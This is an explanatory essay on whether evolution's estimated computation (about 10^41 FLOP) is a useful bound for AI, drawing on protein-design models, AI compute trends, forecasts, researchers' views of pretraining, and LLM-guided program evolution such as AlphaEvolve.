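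EvolutionaryScale defends the word "simulating" by arguing that a model can predict hidden amino acids only if it learns how evolution moves through the space of possible proteins. It also concedes that analysing the ancestry of esmGFP is "paradoxical", since the protein has no natural ancestors. The laboratory results suggest that ESM3 learned many of the constraints on GFPs, but they do not show that it can predict the order in which mutations would spread, because the design process had no population and did not require every intermediate sequence to work.

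### A comparison with laboratory evolution

Directed evolution is a fairer baseline than geological time. In this standard laboratory method, researchers mutate a gene at random, measure the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. *Engineering of highly active and diverse nuclease enzymes by combining machine learning* (Thomas, Belanger and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a model-guided version on the same equipment. The enzyme, NucB, cuts up the DNA that helps hold bacterial films together on chronic wounds. It loses about 80% of its activity at pH 7, the acidity relevant to wound healing, so the team tried to improve its activity at that pH.

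Both campaigns started from the same library of random mutants. For directed evolution, the machine only had to pick out the most active variants. Training a model required estimating each variant's activity, which took much more DNA sequencing, so the models had data on far fewer variants.

| | Model-guided | Directed evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct variants in the starting data | 9,400 | at least 211,000 |
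| Further rounds | 2 | 2 |
| Mutations in the best enzyme | 4 | 3 |
| Activity at pH 7, relative to natural NucB | 19-fold | 12-fold |

The model-guided campaign measured about 23,000 variants, a ninth as many as the directed-evolution starting library alone contained. It reached a 13-fold improvement after one further round, slightly more than directed evolution achieved in two. The difference between the two final enzymes was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the comparison covered only one campaign per method on one enzyme, so luck in the choice of mutations could explain part of it.

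In a larger comparison in the fourth round, a neural network trained on the measurements proposed 1,356 variants, and a simple program proposed 1,540 by recombining the best variants of the previous round. Of the network's variants, 3.9% beat an enzyme that already had an 8-fold improvement, compared with 0.5% of the recombined ones. The network's successful variants were also more varied, with changes at 38 positions instead of 10.

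By both measures, the models cut the number of variants tested by about a factor of ten. That is valuable in a laboratory, where each round of testing takes time and money, but it is far less than the phrase "500 million years" suggests. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* says that recent machine learning approaches still require tens of thousands of measurements or 5 to 10 rounds.

Thomas and colleagues also tested how much evolution's record contributed. In the third round, 4.5% of the variants proposed by a method that adds up the effects of single mutations beat the 8-fold enzyme. The share rose to 23.2% when a model of NucB's natural relatives filtered the proposals first. Even before any measurements, a model trained on 4,600 natural relatives could have discarded the lower-scoring half of the starting variants that had several mutations, while losing only about a tenth of the functional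 ones. That would have nearly halved the number of tests needed to find each working variant.

### Proteins with few known relatives

If these models depend on evolution's record, they should do worse where the record is thin. EvolutionaryScale produced a direct test of this while preparing a version of ESM3 for public release. As a safety precaution, the company removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data, mainly viral proteins and sequences similar to them. It then compared the resulting model with one trained on the unfiltered data with the same amount of computation.

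The test used 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 28 of them on viral proteins, that record how single mutations affect a protein. Hayes's supplement gives the rank correlation between the models' predictions and the measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means none:

| Proteins | Full training data | Viral relatives removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Other | 0.46 | 0.45 |

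Without the viral relatives, the model did no better on viral proteins than a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another across proteins. The computation was the same in both cases and performance on other proteins hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the missing sequences caused the drop. Structure predictions declined less. Their average accuracy on viral proteins fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

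However, when Hayes and colleagues prompted ESM3 with the shapes of artificial symmetric proteins, it generated sequences that shared less than 20% of their amino acids with anything in the training data, and another model predicted with high confidence that they would fold. This prediction is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, and a protein that folds may not do anything useful. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* finds that ESM3 is often biased toward known protein families.

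### Whether to count evolution's computation

The general question is whether the computation attributed to a model should include the search that produced its training data. An engineer who wants a new protein today can leave out evolution's search, because the sequences already exist and can be reused. For this purpose, the relevant figures are the 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP used in training, the much smaller amount used to generate designs, and the laboratory tests.

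An estimate of the computation needed to find working proteins from nothing must account for the data a program starts with. A program that copies a natural GFP from a database always succeeds with almost no computation, but it does no searching. ESM3 did much more than copy, but its training computation alone is not an estimate of the computation needed to discover proteins from nothing either.

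Adding all of evolution's computation to the model's would overstate the computation the model required. Most of evolution contributed nothing to GFPs, and the same sequences can train any number of models. Dividing evolution's computation among those models does not help much, because each share would depend on how many models people happened to train. There is also no suitable total to divide, since the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution leaves out microbes, which made many of the proteins in the training data. Comparing ESM3's training computation with that estimate would therefore not show which search was more efficient.

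A more useful measure is the work needed to replace the data. Kell and Roberts argue that, for a typical protein of 300 to 500 amino acids, 10^5 to 10^6 measured examples are probably enough for a reasonable first model of how sequence affects a property such as an enzyme's speed. If so, a large but feasible set of experiments could replace the data from one protein's natural relatives. But those experiments would normally start from a natural protein that already works, so this measure leaves out the work of discovering the first working sequence. The same problem arises for language models trained on human text, which records what people have already worked out.

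## What large AI models show about the evolution estimate

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human writing. After this stage, called pretraining, AI companies train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. Such models now match or exceed people at many intellectual tasks, and training them took a tiny fraction of the 10^41 FLOP in the evolution estimate.

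### The gap in orders of magnitude

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. The evolution estimate is 2 × 10^14 times larger, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude. Companies have disclosed little about their newer models, so larger runs have probably happened. Training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run by December 2026 took about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which narrows the gap to 13.3 orders of magnitude.

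Before a model's final training run, companies also use computation to test ideas, train models they never release, and generate artificial training data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of spending on research computation at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Counting all research computation, rather than final training alone, therefore multiplies the total by about 4 to 10. The true factor is probably smaller, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the same spending yields fewer FLOP.

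Running finished models for users, called inference, adds about as much computation again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computation roughly evenly between research and inference. Together, these adjustments multiply the computation for a final training run by about 20.

The table applies that factor to Grok 4 and adds some deliberately high totals. These totals assume that every chip runs for a full year at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining actually achieves only 15 to 35% of peak speed.

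| What the total includes | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 |
| The same run with research, data generation and inference, at OpenAI's ratios | 10^28 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, for a year | 5 × 10^28 | 12.3 |
| The chips of five leading AI developers, for a year | 2 × 10^29 | 11.7 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, for a year | 6 × 10^29 | 11.2 |

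The last row uses an estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At peak speed, those chips would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about 500 times less than Cotra's figure for all the animals alive at a typical moment. They would need 160 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

Counting the researchers' own thinking hardly changes the comparison. If 100,000 people worked on AI for 20 years, their brains performed about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

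If training compute grew fivefold a year, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4. But Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, even fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year. Rerunning evolution by brute force therefore remains far from feasible.

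### Abilities reached by December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organisation METR measures such progress by how long a task takes people. Earlier that year, Astral Codex Ten had said in its review of Cotra's forecast that the leading models were just about to reach one day on that scale.

AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians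 confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge and another mathematician also announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's from September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier setting and steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He said that Claude came up with a crucial idea near the end. Even if the work had used every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 for a year, its computation would have been 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate.

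Models perform less evenly on ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Physical skill lags further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household chores and could use 10,000 human demonstrations. The winning entry scored only 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Most adults could do such chores without special training. The result is a year old, so newer systems may do better.

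Models also need far more data than people to learn language. A child hears or reads fewer than about 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless a program saves that information as text. Changing the model's parameters to make the skill permanent usually takes many more examples and can damage older skills.

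Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, considers this damage a fundamental flaw. Training a network on a second task adjusts it to that task alone, even if its performance on the first gets worse. Mixing in old examples prevents much of the loss, so the network has enough capacity for both tasks, but Erden argues that a robot could not keep rehearsing everything it had ever learned. This objection is less serious for a language model, since its developers can store the old text and train on it again.

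### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, and by 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2050 date is no longer plausible, and most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

The article attributes the error mainly to Cotra's assumption about the growth of effective computation, which is the number of FLOP available multiplied by how efficiently training algorithms use them. She and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 140,000 instead of 600.

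Spending on AI and the price of computation grew roughly as predicted, but algorithms improved much faster. Cotra's forecast had their efficiency rising about 30% a year, and it roughly tripled each year. This alone accounts for a factor of 2.3 out of the threefold error in yearly growth. (The article also gives 3.6 as the actual yearly growth in raw computation. One of the two identical figures may be a slip, but the error about algorithms is large either way.)

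Cotra had based her estimate on image-recognition networks. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an early network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed it would halve more slowly for a transformative task, every two to three years, because researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow test but not on a task that no model can yet do. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

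The analyst John Crox put newer, corrected growth rates into Davidson's model and left the evolution estimate unchanged. This moved the model's date for human-level AI by more than a decade, to 2030.

### Whether 10^41 FLOP was a useful bound

Growth rates determine how soon developers reach a given amount of computation, not how much computation the task requires. The failed date is therefore almost no evidence about the evolution estimate, which had only 10% of the forecast's weight. Astral Codex Ten adds that using only the most plausible biological comparison, based on a human brain doing tasks that take hours to days, would barely change the model's dates.

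Testing the estimate as an upper bound means comparing it with the computation that success requires. Cotra defined her estimates in terms of 2020 algorithms, so the comparison must include later efficiency gains. If efficiency tripled each year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 11.9 orders of magnitude below the bound. Models have gained their current abilities with far less computation than the bound, but they have not reached full human-level intelligence.

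The bound had some value in 2020 because some people thought that human-level AI might require an unimaginable amount of computation. It gave a figure for the worst plausible case, though the figure depended on a competent search being at least as efficient as evolution. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would cover the remaining 11.9 orders of magnitude in less than 12 years. That is much sooner than raw computation implies, but it assumes that efficiency gains in language modelling would apply to a rerun of evolution. They might not, because better methods for predicting text need not make simulating worms any faster.

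The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If computing becomes cheap enough, even simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution is affordable. This is a fair criticism of using the estimate to predict a date, because a bound 12 orders of magnitude above current practice cannot be used to predict whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045.

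A much lower estimate in the same report now looks more informative. It starts from the computation in a single human brain from birth to age 32, which Cotra adjusted upward. Epoch AI gives the final median as about 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4's raw total is one-twentieth of that figure, and its total by 2020 standards is about 12 times that figure. Current models are thus close to the adjusted estimate for one human lifetime, though they learn from the writing of many millions of people.

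### What the models inherited

Human text records the work of minds that evolution and culture had already shaped. It contains facts, proofs and computer programs, along with many examples of people explaining, planning and correcting mistakes. A model that learns to predict this text can acquire the results without repeating the search that produced them. Its low training computation therefore does not show that a search from scratch would take little computation, just as ESM3's training computation does not show how hard it is to discover proteins.

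A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on what the search starts with. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each brain performed 10^24 FLOP, which is 32 years of computation at Cotra's rate, together they performed 10^35 FLOP.

| Starting point | What remains to be done | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Train a large model | 5 × 10^26 |
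| Human brains but no culture | Repeat all human thought so far | 10^35 |
| The first neurons | Repeat the evolution of brains | 10^41 |

The middle row is generous, because many people died young and very few wrote anything that survives. It also leaves out the simulation of their surroundings. Even so, inherited text may have cut the computation needed by up to about eight orders of magnitude, compared with learners that had human brains but had to build a civilisation themselves. If those learners also had to start without a brain design, the saving would grow by up to six more orders of magnitude. These savings are relative to history, but a well-designed search might need far less computation than history did at either stage.

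The uneven abilities of current models fit this account. They are strongest where people have written a lot or where a computer can check answers exactly. They are weaker at physical work, for which Erden notes that no comparable record exists. People rarely write down how they balance a tray or judge the grip on a wet glass. This pattern is only suggestive, because physical skills might also be inherently harder. Animals were evolving them for hundreds of millions of years before anyone did mathematics.

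Erden also argues that no model, however large, can learn from data outside its training set, and that this limits how far AI can expand knowledge. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against a broad version of this claim, because nobody had written such a proof before. A system can combine existing knowledge and test the results. Mathematics suits this because a proof checker gives reliable feedback without new human examples, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Where every test takes months in a laboratory, a system could still propose new ideas but would learn much more slowly which ones work.

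The usual reply to the inheritance objection is that engineers can take whichever available route needs the least computation. The text already exists, and nobody has to produce it again before training the next model. The computation needed to build a capable AI system now therefore depends on what development requires from today's starting point, and the evolution estimate is at most a fallback. This reply is sound, and it supports Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty. It does not support their argument from evolutionary algorithms, which assumes that a computer repeats the optimisation itself.

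The method that needs the least computation must also be able to reach the goal. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. After that, further gains have to come from other kinds of data, experience that systems generate themselves, or learning more from each example.

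### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

In interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 and 2026, four leading AI researchers discussed whether pretraining does for AI models what evolution did for animals. They disagreed more about what evolution contributed to human learning than about how much computation training takes.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in October 2025. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so evolution must have built most of that skill into its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy described imitating internet text as the practical way to reach a starting point from which a model can learn by reinforcement. He said that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general methods for solving problems, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He suspected that the knowledge sometimes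 holds models back because they rely on it too much, and hoped that researchers could separate out the methods.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Models begin with random parameters, whereas a baby's brain already has specialised regions with suitable connections, so he thought it less surprising that models need trillions of words. On this view, comparing a model's training data with one child's experience understates how efficiently the model learns, because the child also benefits from what it inherited through evolution.

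Buckman takes the analogy further and compares learning within a prompt to human learning. Pretraining and evolution are both slow and compress a vast amount of experience, while the learning that follows is fast and works from a few examples. But he notes that the analogy fails in places, because large models have more parameters than human DNA has letters and start a session knowing far more than a newborn. Pretraining passes on a large part of culture as well as a substitute for instinct.

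Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubted in November 2025 that evolved knowledge fully explains why people need less data than AI models to learn. He accepted that it could explain much of human vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably from little data, and evolution had no time to prepare us for either. He inferred that humans have a better general way of learning, not just better starting knowledge.

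Sutskever's argument is plausible but not decisive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, language and planning. If he is right, evolution found a learning rule that pretraining has not reproduced, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to find one as good. The success of current models would then show that enough data can partly compensate for a worse rule, but not that engineers have matched the outer loop.

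Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected the substitution more firmly in September 2025. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and has no goal that would make one outcome better than another. Animals learn by acting and observing the consequences, and he doubted that imitating text gives a system a useful starting point for learning this way. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

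Reinforcement learning after pretraining weakens Sutton's argument about goals, because it rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or a working program. The 2026 proofs also show that text is a very useful start for at least some learning of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about a squirrel's abilities, such as judging distances, remembering where it hid its food and recovering from a slip on a branch, because a system that learned mostly from text gets little practice at these.

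### Language models as mutation operators

Pretrained models can also replace random mutation in an evolutionary algorithm that searches for programs. Most random changes break a program, but a language model trained on a huge amount of human-written code can propose sensible edits.

In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI compared random mutation with mutation by a language model. They put one or more bugs into a short program that computes the parity of four bits, and measured how often a single mutation repaired all of them. As they added bugs, the success rate of random mutation fell much faster than that of the language model. Random mutation has to make several correct edits by luck, but a model that can infer what the program is meant to do can make them together.

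AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, applied this idea to open problems. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It selects a parent program and some other successful programs from a database.
2. It puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes to the parent's code.
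3. It runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. It adds promising programs to the database, where they can become parents.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and evolved that program rather than the multiplication method itself. Each candidate program was scored on the smallest number of multiplications for which it found an exact method, and on how many of its random starts succeeded. The second measure meant that a program could score higher even when the first had not improved. The successful program was 15 mutations from the original.

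Novikov and colleagues then removed parts of the system on two tasks, matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. In one test they removed evolution, so the models kept editing the original program and could not build on earlier successes. In another, the system used only a smaller language model. Both versions did clearly worse than the full system, so the quality of proposals and the ability to build on improvements both mattered on these tasks. Neither test replaced the language model with random mutation.

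Robert Lange and colleagues at the company Sakana AI introduced a newer system, ShinkaEvolve, in September 2025. On the task of fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible, it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result after testing only about 150 programs. The team also found that favouring programs with high scores and few offspring as parents worked better than always mutating the best program or choosing parents at random. Pursuing several lines of improvement can keep the search from getting stuck on the first good one.

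Yonatan Gideoni and colleagues question how much the evolutionary part of code-evolution systems contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), they compared these systems with much simpler methods, including one that asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems on mathematical bounds, machine learning competitions and the design of AI agents. On the mathematical problems, how people framed the search and the expert knowledge in the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary procedure.

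These results don't necessarily conflict with AlphaEvolve's tests. Asking a model for independent programs works if it can find a good solution in one proposal, which happens more often when the model is strong and an expert has already narrowed the problem. A solution that takes 15 successive changes may still require the search to keep partial successes. Rui Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, with earlier models, that using a language model alone to search for algorithms worked much worse than combining the model with evolution.

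An informed mutation, such as an edit written by a language model, takes far more computation than flipping a random symbol, which takes almost none. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so writing a 2,000-token edit takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, not counting the prompt. The extra computation is worthwhile when each test also takes a lot of computation. A test that runs for an hour on a single H100 at peak speed uses 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, enough to write about 9,000 such edits. If each test takes only a millionth of a second, a blind search could test a vast number of candidates with the computation needed to write one edit, and would do better wherever small improvements lead steadily to the goal.
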